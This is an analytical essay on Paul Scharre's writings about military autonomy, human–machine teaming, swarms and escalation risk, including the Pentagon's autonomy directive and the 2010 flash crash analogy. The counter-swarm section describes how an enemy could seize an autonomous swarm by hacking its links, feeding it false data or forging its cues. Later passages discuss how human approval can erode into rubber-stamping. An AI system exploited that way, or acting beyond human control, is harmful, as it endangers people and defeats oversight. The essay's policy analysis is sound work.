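# Paul Scharre's War on the Rocks essays on autonomy, human–machine teaming and AI competition

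## What are the essays, and what does Scharre mean by autonomy?

War on the Rocks is an American online magazine of commentary on war, strategy and defense policy, written mostly by soldiers, officials, diplomats and scholars. In 2014 and 2015 it published several essays by Paul Scharre on how armed forces could use robots and how much they should delegate to the machines.

Scharre came to the subject as a soldier. He led a reconnaissance team in the US Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion and served several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to his profile at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank where he is now executive vice president. In 2007, as he told TIME in 2023, his unit in Iraq came across a roadside bomb. He expected a technician in a heavy suit, but a small robot arrived instead. From 2008 to 2013 he worked at the Pentagon, where he led the working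 group that drafted its policy on autonomy in weapons. He favors military robots but also worries about accidents with them, which he admits is a minority view among people in national security.

### The Pentagon's directive

Scharre's group drafted Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. By the definition that the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further input from its operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it calls for commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it requires senior officials to review some weapons before development and again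 before fielding. It does not require a person to approve each attack, although officials and commentators often speak as if it did, a mistake that Horowitz (2025) set out to correct in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), dated 25 January, replaced the 2012 version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton's *Winning by the Rules* (2026) still described the directive's senior review as a current requirement and listed revision among the remedies under debate, which suggests that the 2023 text was in force then. It is uncertain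 whether the Pentagon has issued the update since. Congress may also set its own rules, which a Senate committee has approved, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### The essays and the third offset

The main essays, in order:

- January 2014: Scharre and Brimley (2014), in *20YY*, forecast a way of war in which cheap, networked robots do the fighting at the front while people direct the mission and authorize strikes.
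- July 2014: in "How to Lose the Robotics Revolution" Scharre warns that the United States could squander its early lead.
- October 2014: in "Do Drones Have a Future?" he considers the prospects of uninhabited aircraft, his preferred term for aircraft with nobody on board.
- February to March 2015: "The Coming Swarm", a series of six articles, accompanies a CNAS report of the same name.
- 2015: in "Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future" he defends combat aircraft without a pilot on board.

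A 2016 essay, *American Strategy and the Six Phases of Grief*, is about the phases into which the US military divides its war plans and does not discuss robots. Scharre made most of his later arguments outside War on the Rocks. *Army of None* (2018), a book, makes his full case that machines could escalate a fight faster than people can stop it, and a second book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), gives his account of national power in AI. In the Texas National Security Review, a scholarly journal, he disputed that an AI arms race is under way and, with Megan Lamberth, examined whether arms control could work for military AI.

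"The Coming Swarm" was part of Beyond Offset, a joint project of the magazine and CNAS. The name refers to the "third offset strategy", the Pentagon's search, from 2014, for technology that would sustain American military dominance. In the first offset, in the 1950s, the United States relied on nuclear weapons to make up for the Soviet bloc's larger armies. In the second, from the 1970s, it developed guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors. By 2014 this second advantage was shrinking. Scharre and Brimley pointed out that guided weapons had spread to rival states and even to non-state groups, so American ships, aircraft and bases were becoming easier to find and hit.

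The force was also shrinking. Scharre (2015) reports in *Unleash the Swarm* that the base budgets of the US Navy and Air Force grew by 22% and 27% after inflation from 2001 to 2008, but the number of ships fell by 10% and the number of aircraft by 20%. In November 2014 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, asked the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, to compare large numbers of simple, disposable systems with small numbers of complex ones. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, had already written about saturating an enemy's defenses with small robots in the CNAS report behind "20YY", in January of that year. Scharre was therefore addressing a department whose second-ranking official shared much of his premise.

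Scharre and Brimley wrote that robotics draws on commercial technology that anyone can buy, and that the change to robotics would come whether or not the United States moved first. This fits awkwardly with the idea of an offset. Stealth and satellite navigation began as American military projects, and rivals took years to copy them. An edge in robotics has to come from using the machines better, since owning them gives little advantage.

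In *Unleash the Swarm*, Scharre defines a swarm as separate elements that coordinate and adapt their movements so that a coherent whole emerges. He distinguishes this from large numbers alone, writing that "a deluge is not a swarm". His model is the ant colony. Each ant lays a scent trail as it carries food home. Ants on the shorter route get back sooner, so the scent there grows stronger and more ants follow it. The colony finds the best path although no single ant knows which one it is. Robot swarms differ in that people design them and give them a task. They can also combine different kinds of machines and communicate over long distances.

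Scharre takes his history from a monograph by John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, who saw warfare developing from melee, in which everyone fights alone, through massed formations and maneuver to swarming. Each step needed better communication than the one before. Swarming needs the most, because many small elements must share information quickly, accept losses and act without waiting for orders. Scharre thinks this makes it hard for human troops and well suited to robots. He offers little evidence from combat, and acknowledges that military concepts for swarming were "largely unexplored". His examples of the technology are a Navy demonstration with small boats on the James River and research toward a dogfight of 50 drones against 50. But the practical point is sound, because a large force of cheap robots becomes expensive if each one needs its own remote pilot. The machines have to do more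 by themselves, so Scharre begins the series by asking what that means.

### Three dimensions of autonomy

In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, Scharre (2015) defines autonomy in its simplest form as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input once someone has activated it. This broad definition includes robot vacuum cleaners, anti-lock brakes, and the system on some military aircraft that takes control when a disoriented pilot is about to hit the ground. Other writers had tried to sort such machines into numbered "levels of autonomy", but their levels rarely agreed, and the Defense Science Board had rejected the idea. Scharre attributes the confusion to people using one word for three properties that vary independently.

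One aspect of autonomy is the command relationship between person and machine. A machine that performs a function, then stops and waits for a person before continuing, has a human "in the loop" and is often called semiautonomous. If the machine continues by itself while a person watches and can intervene, the human is "on the loop". If nobody can intervene, the human is "out of the loop", and the machine is commonly called "fully autonomous".

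People also use "autonomy" to describe how complex a machine is. They tend to call a machine automatic if it responds in a simple mechanical way, like a tripwire, and automated if it follows more elaborate rules. Some reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn, or that behave in ways nobody could predict from the code. Scharre concedes that these categories have no clear boundaries.

Then there is the task. To call a machine autonomous without naming the function it performs is, for Scharre, meaningless, because functions differ so much in difficulty and risk. His examples sort as follows:

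| Machine | Task | Human's place once it is running | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Explode when something triggers it | Out of the loop | Automatic |
| Toaster | Brown the bread and stop | Out of the loop | Automatic |
| Mechanical thermostat | Hold a temperature that a person set | Out of the loop while the house is empty | Automatic |
| Learning thermostat | Control the heating, adjusting to the household's habits | Out of the loop while the house is empty | Autonomous, in the sense of self-learning |
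| Self-driving car | Drive to a destination that a person chose | On the loop if someone can take over, otherwise out | Automated |

The mine and the toaster match in everything except the task, and the task is where all the danger lies. The two thermostats differ in complexity, yet the cleverer one has gained no authority over anything but the heating. With the car, the answer changes from one function to the next: the machine steers and the passenger decides where to go. (Scharre classed self-driving cars as rule-based in 2015. Driving software that learns from data would sit further along his scale.)

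The command relationship can change while the machine and its task stay the same. Scharre's 2014 essay for the legal website Just Security, *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, describes the Patriot missile defense system and its naval counterpart, Aegis. Both have a mode in which a person approves each engagement and a wartime mode in which the system fires at any incoming threat that meets its settings, while the crew supervises.

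Any combination of the dimensions is possible, but in use they affect one another. Scharre notes that a Patriot crew in the supervised mode can shut the system down, but may not know that it is malfunctioning until it has fired at the wrong target. Being "on the loop" can therefore mean anything from close control to little more than the ability to switch the machine off, depending on how fast the task runs and how well the operator can predict what the machine will do.

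### What replaces "full autonomy"

Scharre dismisses the question of when robots will reach "full autonomy" because autonomy has no single scale, and so no top end. He accepts "fully autonomous" as a label for a particular function with no human able to intervene, but objects to applying it to a whole machine. No system will perform every possible military task, and even a robot out of radio contact carries out a mission and works within limits that people chose. He would rather ask which tasks a person does and which a machine does, a question that leads to the human–machine teams he later called centaurs.

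The phrase "fully autonomous" is still in use. Arms Control Today reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in "fully autonomous weapons". On Scharre's account, such a clause needs to specify which function is autonomous, and the natural one is choosing targets.

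Scharre proposes "operationally relevant autonomy" in place of full autonomy, meaning enough autonomy to get the job done. How much is enough depends on the mission, the surroundings and communications. For an aircraft, it might mean taking off, flying between points and landing by itself while a person makes the mission-level decisions. The Global Hawk and Gray Eagle drones already had this in 2015. Ground vehicles could follow a leader in a convoy but could not yet navigate among obstacles and people without a communications link. Undersea vehicles, which face few obstacles and have poor communications, were already carrying out missions without direct supervision.

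This standard is useful for deciding what to buy or build, but less useful for deciding what to allow a machine to do, and the essay does not clearly separate the two questions. Scharre writes that an aircraft cut off from its operators could already strike fixed targets programmed in advance, but that striking "targets of opportunity" would require a human in the loop. He does not explain whether the obstacle is technical or a matter of policy. It cannot be purely technical for every kind of target, because his essay from the previous year describes a weapon that finds and attacks radars without human help.

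### A drone that loses its link

That weapon is the Israeli Harpy. It is a useful comparison for a type of small attack drone that has come into use in Ukraine, with software that keeps steering toward the target after jamming has cut the radio link. Suppose the pilot marks a tank on the video feed and then the link fails. A person chose the target, but people are now out of the loop for steering and detonation because nobody can call the drone back. Even if the software that recognizes the tank is highly complex, the drone is not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, because a human selected the target. Scharre classifies "fire and forget" homing missiles the same way, and armed forces have used homing weapons since the Second World War.

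If the link fails before the pilot has marked anything, and the software searches for whatever looks like a tank, the machine chooses the target instead of the pilot. The drone then works like the Harpy, which flies over a wide area and dives on any radar that meets its criteria. Whoever launches a Harpy knows the area but not which radar it will hit. The drone's airframe, camera and software could be identical whether or not the pilot marked a target before the link failed.

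A harder case falls in between, when the marked tank drives behind trees, the drone loses sight of it, and a vehicle comes out on the other side. Scharre's closest example is an air-to-air missile that locks on only after launch. The pilot still chooses the target, by firing the missile toward a point where it will detect only the aircraft he means to hit. By that reasoning, a drone that finds its target again over a field with only one tank is carrying out a human decision, but if it does so over a busy road, it may be making a new one. The three dimensions distinguish these cases well, but only for someone who knows what the operator knew and intended. An inspector examining the drone afterward could not tell them apart, which is a serious weakness if the definition is to support a treaty.

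The dispute over definitions continued in 2026. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July, says that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely conflate the narrower terms, but it calls only for tighter wording. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, goes further and treats the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This exposes a gap in Scharre's scheme. His examples are single machines, and if software elsewhere in a network nominates the target, studying the drone alone will miss the decision that matters. His method of asking about functions can easily be applied to the network, though.

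### Autonomy or agency

Adam Elkus, a columnist at the magazine and at the time a doctoral student in computational social science, would have dropped the word "autonomy". In his War on the Rocks article *Secret Agent Man*, he identifies at least four meanings: a program's ability to reason about alternatives, its ability to act without human intervention, an organism's ability to keep itself alive, and the popular idea of a program that runs and carries out decisions unattended. (The second and fourth are hard to tell apart.) He agrees with Scharre that you can't judge how intelligent a machine is by how often a person intervenes, since a few lines of code can run unattended for years.

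Elkus proposes to talk about agents instead, meaning software that controls its own internal state and its outward behavior. He argues that people want to know whether the machine will do something they don't want, and who will answer for it. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party acts on another's behalf and may not do what the other wants. Officers face it whenever they give a subordinate an objective and leave the method open. Simpler programs are not necessarily safer, because one with every move written in advance can do worse than one that weighs its options when a situation arises that its designer never imagined.

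The two accounts are compatible, but Scharre's is more useful for describing a weapon, because we can't say how much we trust it until we know its task and who can intervene. Elkus includes the environment, which Scharre's three dimensions leave out, and writes that a machine's behavior comes from its makeup, task and environment together. Scharre brings the environment in only later, through operationally relevant autonomy and his attention to how a weapon is used, even though the environment distinguished the empty field from the busy road. The comparison with a subordinate is weaker on accountability, which Elkus lists among the things people care about. An army can court-martial a soldier who fires on the wrong vehicle, but when a drone does it, the blame has to fall on whoever built, approved or launched the drone, and the idea of agency does not determine which.

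## Do people and machines fight better together?

Scharre thinks people and machines fight better together because they fail in different ways. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, the fourth article of "The Coming Swarm", Scharre (2015) argues that machines do better than people at tasks that need speed, precision or repetition in fairly orderly surroundings. But machine intelligence is "brittle". A program that is excellent at chess or driving can fail badly in conditions it wasn't programmed for. People are slower and less exact, but they adapt and can handle ambiguity, so the best system uses both.

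Later in 2015 Scharre turned this into a rule for what he called the centaur model of command. Machines do the simple tasks that engineers can automate, and people keep the decisions that depend on context and judgment. He admits that armed forces will have to experiment to find the right mix, which will change as machines improve. Operators will also need training to recognize when a machine is about to go wrong, which may be the hardest part of the job.

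In *Man, the Machine, and War*, Adam Elkus describes how Robert Work put centaur teams at the core of the Pentagon's third offset strategy. Elkus traces the idea to J. C. R. Licklider, a computing pioneer who wrote in 1960 that people should set goals and judge results while computers did the routine work. Licklider's examples included planning a battle. Elkus rules out full automation because of the "irony of automation", which is that taking people out of a system to make work easier often creates unintended problems.

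Scharre qualified his argument by saying that machines would keep their limits "barring major advances" in methods such as neural networks. Those advances came and invalidated his main example.

### What happened to centaur chess

The word "centaur" comes from chess. In "advanced chess", a player uses a program to evaluate possible moves and try out sequences before choosing one. Scharre writes that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, founded the field after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1996 and again in a 1997 rematch. In fact, Kasparov lost the first game in 1996 but won that match 4–2, then lost the rematch 3½–2½. The error doesn't affect Scharre's argument, which depends on the claim that a person and a program together play better than either one alone.

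Scharre has acknowledged that human–machine teams are no longer the best chess players. In a discussion of centaur warfare on a US Army War College podcast (Scharre and Sparrow, 2023, in *AI*), he said that such teams had been the best for a time but that now "the human just gets in the way". He cited Kasparov's newer image of the "shepherd", who chooses the right program for a job and leaves the program to do it.

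Chess was always an odd model for war. Its rules never change and both players see the whole board, so a chess program rarely meets the kind of surprise that exposes brittleness. The end of centaur chess therefore doesn't show that centaurs will fail in combat, but it removes the best evidence that they succeed. That leaves the weaker claim that a person improves the team only while they know or notice something the machine doesn't.

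Experiments outside chess suggest the same. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations beat people working alone, but on average they did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Teaming improved results when people outperformed the AI and worsened them when the AI outperformed people. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, such as spotting fake images or diagnosing patients. Approving a target is also a decision, but these averages may understate what a person adds in war, because an enemy will try to deceive a targeting system, a problem that doctors reading X-rays don't face.

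### The exchange with Mike Pietrucha

Colonel Mike Pietrucha had flown 156 combat missions in Air Force fighters as an electronic warfare officer. He wrote *Why the Next Fighter Will Be Manned, and the One After That* (Pietrucha, 2015), published in War on the Rocks on 5 August, in response to people such as Navy secretary Ray Mabus, who had said the F-35 would almost certainly be the last crewed strike fighter his department bought.

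Pietrucha argues that a replacement for the crew must master three skills, of which flying is the easiest. Flying includes working out what has gone wrong when the instruments are misleading. In 2012 a Predator drone crashed in Afghanistan after a fault in its propeller control, partly because the crew's checklist was wrong. An autonomous aircraft would have had the same faulty checklist in its software. He says that when you would put your family on a pilotless airliner from New York to Edinburgh in midwinter, the technology will be "almost a third of the way there".

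The crew also has to change the plan under fire. In 1968 two American airmen attacked an airfield in North Vietnam in a Phantom with one engine dead and part of a wing missing. They were flying too slowly for their cluster bombs to work, so they jettisoned bombs, fuel tanks and missiles onto two parked bombers and disabled both. Pietrucha thinks a machine would have aborted the attack. Finally, the crew has to decide what to hit and foresee the consequences. Pietrucha adds that aviators pass on what they learn, and that an air force without them would lose a century of this knowledge.

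Scharre's reply, *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future*, accepts much of this. He agrees that machines won't soon match people at choosing targets, but says they don't have to. Software can find and track possible targets and send snapshots to a person, who makes the final decision. Snapshots need far less bandwidth than video, so they can travel over links that are hard to detect or jam. He shows a 12-kilobyte frame from an air strike in Iraq that is clear enough for a trained operator to tell a tank from a bus. He writes that a 56K modem from the 1990s could send two such frames a second with capacity to spare.

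Scharre's sum is wrong. A byte is eight bits, so a 12-kilobyte image is 96 kilobits and takes about 1.7 seconds to send at 56 kilobits a second. Sending two images a second would require 192 kilobits a second, more than three times what the modem could carry. Scharre probably read the 56 kilobits as kilobytes, which would leave room for two images and some control signals.

The mistake hardly matters when the target is a parked missile launcher, since a new picture every two seconds is plenty. Scharre also used the modem only as a comparison, and a link of about 200 kilobits a second would achieve his figure with far less bandwidth than high-definition video needs.

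One of Pietrucha's own stories is a harder test. In April 1999 an F-15E crew was guiding a bomb toward a suspected radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened and showed a tower. The crew recognized a church and looked for somewhere safe, and with three seconds left the weapons officer announced that he was ditching the bomb in a field. Scharre answers, correctly, that a 15-kilobyte image is enough to identify the church. But each image takes 2.1 seconds on his modem, so the operator would have seen four still pictures in the nine seconds the crew used. The first might have been enough to call off the strike, but finding an empty field would have been harder, and the new steering command would have needed time to get back.

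The same story also supports Scharre's case, though neither man points this out. The weapons officer was watching through an infrared camera in the bomb's nose and steering the bomb by remote control from the aircraft. The judgment that Pietrucha admires required a good picture, a remote link with little delay and a trained person, but that person didn't have to be aboard the bomb.

So the argument holds for military vehicles in the open, and for last-second doubts if the link is faster than the one Scharre describes. It is weaker on who picks the snapshots. If software crops the image tightly around what it classifies as a radar, the person approving the strike may never see a church beside it.

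### The forecasts in late 2026

Pietrucha was right about the next fighter. In March 2025, the Air Force revealed the F-47, which will carry a pilot, two weeks after presenting its first uncrewed fighters, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The F-47 had not flown by early October 2026 (Trevithick, *How The Groundwork For F-47 Flight Testing Is Being Laid*, 2026), and its first flight is scheduled for 2028 (Stassis, *F-47 program producing test aircraft, on schedule for 2028 flight*, 2026). The Air Force plans to buy at least 185, according to a Chinese news report (环球网, *美国空军：六代机F-47首飞目标仍锁定2028年*, 2026), which adds that Boeing won the contract for the Navy's next carrier fighter on 29 September. Mabus will have been wrong if that aircraft has a cockpit.

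The uncrewed fighters, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, are meant to fly beside crewed fighters and take direction from them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’* describes them as semi-autonomous. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two models into production, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril. It buys the software separately, from a pool of six competing companies, so that it can replace the software without replacing the aircraft. In June it expected to have more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. By September the goal had become 500 by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026).

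This is close to what Scharre predicted. He had called a near-term future with no crewed aircraft "simply silly", and expected pilots to direct uncrewed "loyal wingmen" for decades. But Pietrucha had also written that uncrewed "consort" aircraft were nearly within reach. He doubted only that they could adequately replace a human wingman, and the plans are closer to Scharre's view on that point. Ryan (2026), in *Air Force Plans 500 Autonomous Fighters By 2032*, reports that the new aircraft will take over missions that crewed fighters now fly. However, the Air Force is hedging by also seeking 1,509 combat-ready fighters by 2035, 40% of them F-35s (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force outlines the fighter fleet it needs by 2035*). The wingmen have only just entered production, so Pietrucha's doubt about how they would perform in a real fight still stands.

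### Commanding a swarm

A pilot can approve snapshots from two or three wingmen. But one image from each of fifty drones would take nearly a minute and a half to arrive over Scharre's 56K link, and someone would then have to look at them all. In *Commanding the Swarm*, Scharre concludes that people will have to direct the swarm as a whole, and describes four ways its members could coordinate.

| Model | How it works | Speed | Predictability | Bandwidth |
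|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Every robot reports to one planner, which gives each a task | Finds a good plan quickly, reacts slowly to surprises | Highest | High |
| Hierarchical | Squad-level controllers direct small groups and answer to controllers above them | Squads can react locally within the larger plan | Fairly high | High, because reports still go up the chain |
| Consensus | Robots vote, or bid for tasks in an auction | Takes time to reach agreement | Lower | Low |
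| Emergent | Each robot reacts to its neighbors or to changes in its surroundings | Reacts at once, may need many rounds to find the best solution | Lowest | Little or none |

(Scharre discusses predictability mainly for fully decentralized swarms; the middle rows are an inference from that.)

In an auction, each drone might broadcast how much fuel it would need to reach a target, and the drone with the lowest figure would take the job. The messages are short, so a weak radio link is enough. Emergent coordination can work without radio, as when birds in a flock watch one another or termites respond to what other termites have built. An enemy can't jam that kind of communication or cripple the whole swarm by destroying one controller. Scharre compares such a swarm to the Allied paratroopers who landed scattered across Normandy on D-Day. Their detailed plans were useless, but the Germans found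 it almost impossible to counter so many small groups acting on simple instructions.

People can steer a swarm by giving it a full plan, setting a task such as finding targets, or adjusting its members' preferences. A commander could mark a map with simulated scent that draws vehicles toward targets and repels them from threats. A team could also divide the work, with one person monitoring the vehicles' health, another setting goals and a third approving any use of force. Scharre's ideal swarm would change how it coordinated as conditions changed, using bandwidth when available and otherwise coordinating locally.

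That flexibility fits badly with the centaur model. Jamming is a reason to switch to emergent coordination, which makes the swarm harder to predict, but it also cuts off the person who approves attacks. To keep the decision to kill, a commander would have to approve specific targets beforehand or forbid the swarm to attack once it loses contact. Either choice gives up some of the advantage of swarming. Scharre lists risk among the factors that should determine the coordination model, but he doesn't say which decisions must stay with a person when the link fails.

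### Centaurs or minotaurs

The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, think Scharre has the roles reversed. They expect that in many military teams the machine will do the thinking and people will do the physical work. Their title refers to the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body, whereas a centaur has a human head and a horse's body.

Sparrow and Henschke's main reason is that AI is advancing faster than robotics. Software can already plan routes and rank targets, but robots struggle with mud, snow and loading a gun. Work is already divided this way in Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm stores goods wherever that will save time, so workers need a handheld device to find anything. The two think the early success of drones has hidden the problem, because an aircraft meets few obstacles and doesn't have to pick anything up. On land, soldiers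 might haul and load a weapon while a computer chooses the targets.

A machine can end up in command without anyone formally putting it in charge. The US Army has been developing a headset that shows soldiers tactical data, and has asked companies about adding software that detects targets and helps to plan missions. The software would only give advice, but if it is usually right and has access to more sensors than the soldier does, ignoring it puts comrades at risk, and soldiers gradually come to treat its advice as orders. People also tend to trust reliable machines too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Sparrow and Henschke therefore suspect that some supposed centaurs are already minotaurs. One is C-RAM, an automated gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. Scharre treats it as a model centaur because a person authorizes each engagement, but that step gives the person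 little control if they never refuse.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though reliable gauges contradicted it. Trained crews may do better than students.

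Over-reliance also varies with how much people know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew most. In 2015 Scharre worried mostly about distrust, pointing out that people dwell on the rare accident that a human driver would have avoided. The survey suggests that both problems exist, and that a short introductory course could move people from distrust to over-reliance.

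Sparrow and Henschke see strong moral arguments for minotaurs. If machines pick targets faster and more accurately, they will save soldiers' lives and reduce friendly fire, and a country fighting for a just cause ought to fight effectively. They weigh these arguments against Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should treat people merely as tools, and the republican idea that people are unfree when they live under arbitrary power. A machine can't respect a soldier or give reasons for an order as a person can. But human generals also send soldiers to die for larger purposes, often without explanation, so neither objection clearly separates machine command from ordinary command. Sparrow and Henschke still feel that something is wrong with letting a machine send people to their deaths. They expect the law to assign blame to someone further up the chain of command.

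They also concede that the contrast is overdrawn. A squad that takes directions from software is a minotaur, but if a human officer commands the software, the larger unit is a centaur. Both labels can be true of the same army, which makes them less like rival predictions. This doesn't help the soldiers in the squad, who take directions from software either way.

On the podcast Scharre called the article "a great paper" and took it as a warning, without trying to show that minotaurs were unlikely. He asked which tasks people should keep even if machines could do them better. Where only accuracy counts, as in driving, he would hand the task over once the machine is safer. He saw decisions about the use of force as different, because they are "the essence of the military profession" and someone has to be responsible for them. He had made a similar point to Pietrucha in 2015, when he wrote that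 many decisions in war have no objectively right answer, and by 2023 his argument relied mostly on it.

This is a better defense than the chess comparison, but it has a drawback that the original argument avoided. In 2015 keeping a person in the team was supposed to make it fight better. If a person now sometimes makes the team fight worse, an army has to accept a disadvantage for the sake of responsibility, and Scharre acknowledged that a country that fights badly could lose everything. Sparrow doubted that armies would keep accepting that disadvantage against an enemy whose machines were winning. He also warned that human generals might lose their skills if they stopped using them, which would make it hard to return to human command.

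However, when Sparrow asked people who said AI would outperform humans whether they would build submarines with no room for a crew, few were willing. Scharre said that armed forces had been slow to adopt AI, which took only about 1% of the Pentagon's budget, and that officers were among the most conservative people he had met about it. But keeping people involved doesn't ensure that they make the decisions. An army could test this by slipping false targets into exercises and counting how often its operators reject them.

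## Does machine speed make war harder to control?

In 2015 Scharre wrote only a few sentences about speed. Near the end of "The Human Element in Robotic Warfare", he wrote that automation could make combat faster and more chaotic without making it easier to control: "Wars that start quickly may not end quickly." He was warning against the hope that robots would bring short, easy wars, and he didn't explain how a faster war would get out of control.

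The last article in the series, *Counter-Swarm* (Scharre, 2015), describes a more concrete danger, which is that an enemy could steal a swarm. Scharre presents this as the most ambitious way to defeat one. He takes the idea from a slave-making ant whose queen enters a rival colony, kills its queen and takes her place, so that the workers raise the intruder's young. An enemy might do the same by hacking the swarm's communications, feeding the robots false data, or planting signals in the environment that trigger the behavior the enemy wants. For example, a swarm that follows simulated scent would be vulnerable to anyone who could forge the scent.

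Autonomy makes such a theft more damaging. To steal a remotely piloted drone, an intruder has to imitate the control data its pilot sends, which is laborious for one aircraft and much more so for fifty. A highly autonomous force can already fly, search and attack on its own. Scharre thought an intruder might turn it on its owner with "a few lines of code", and nobody would be on board to switch it off.

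Scharre calls his defense a "human firewall". If machines need a person's approval before they use force, an intruder has to fake the approval as well as the data. The person may also notice when something makes no sense, such as a sudden request to attack a friendly base. Scharre would still automate much of the machines' other work.

The firewall works only if the person has information that the intruder doesn't control. An operator who sees only the swarm's picture of a false target will probably approve the attack. Approval also takes time, and Scharre's later work is about why armed forces may decide they can't spare it.

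### The race for speed

In *Army of None*, Scharre takes up Robert Work's 2016 question of how the United States should respond if its competitors hand decisions to "Terminators" that decide faster, even if they decide badly.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) treats competition for speed as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Suppose one country lets its weapons fire without waiting for human approval and gains a few seconds. Its rival, whose crews still approve each shot, now expects to lose an exchange of fire, so it automates too, even if its officers believe people make better decisions. The first country has lost its lead and automates more. Neither gains a lasting advantage, but people on both sides make fewer of the decisions.

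Scharre cites poison gas in the First World War as a precedent for a contest that leaves everyone worse off. Fear of French work on gas helped drive Germany's program, and soldiers on both sides suffered without either side gaining much.

More than 30 countries already have missile defenses with a supervised automatic mode like the Patriot's. Scharre fears that this limited machine control will spread to the rest of the battlefield. Each side's machines would then react to the other side's machines, which its engineers could not have tested against because armies do not share their software with their enemies. If the fighting escalated, political leaders would be trying to stop forces that act faster than leaders can decide. Some Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outruns human decisions a "battlefield singularity", and American writers call the result "hyperwar".

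In *Army of None*, a 2018 Carnegie Council talk, Scharre discussed a Chinese crew's seizure of an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, which China later returned. He imagined the same encounter with a Chinese robot seizing an American one that had instructions to shoot anything that grabbed it. Each robot's rules might look reasonable to the people who wrote them, but together they would lead to gunfire that neither government ordered.

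An experiment described in *Army of None* shows how little people may have left to do when drones fight autonomously. At Camp Roberts in California, researchers from the Naval Postgraduate School set ten small drones against ten others in a mock dogfight. Each drone followed a simple rule, called Greedy Shooter, to maneuver for a shot at an enemy. The commanders chose a behavior, such as "attack", and clicked a button. One round ended 3–3 and another 7–4, and the winning commander joked that he had pushed the button. The test supports Scharre's claim that people become spectators, but it doesn't show whether the fighting would escalate. The shots were simulated, both teams ran the same software, and neither had bigger weapons to turn to.

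### The 2010 flash crash

Scharre's argument about escalation relies on an analogy with the stock market. On 6 May 2010 a trader set out to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the trader had a program make the sales at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

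That rule could create a feedback loop in which the program's selling raised trading volume and the higher volume made it sell faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would offer 900 in the next. If alarmed traders pushed the volume up to 50,000, it would offer 4,500.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the sequence. Between 2:32 and 2:45 in the afternoon, the program sold about 35,000 contracts. Together, all "fundamental" sellers, those who wanted to change their holdings rather than just trade in and out, sold a net total of about 80,000. Fundamental buyers took about 50,000, leaving about 30,000 for short-term traders to absorb. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers began to return and the price recovered, although the program kept selling until 2:51. The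 Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points before closing down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

The trading programs could cause a crash without anyone intending one, and Scharre's argument relies on this point. But the slide lasted 13 minutes, long enough for a person to switch a program off. The difficulty seems to have come as much from seeing what all the programs were doing together as from the speed of any single trade.

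A five-second pause was possible because the exchange could stop everyone at once, so no trader lost by stopping. Regulators can also force competing firms to accept such "circuit breakers". Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent. Each state controls only its own weapons, and whichever stops first is exposed if the other carries on. Enemies do agree to ceasefires, but they have to negotiate them at human speed.

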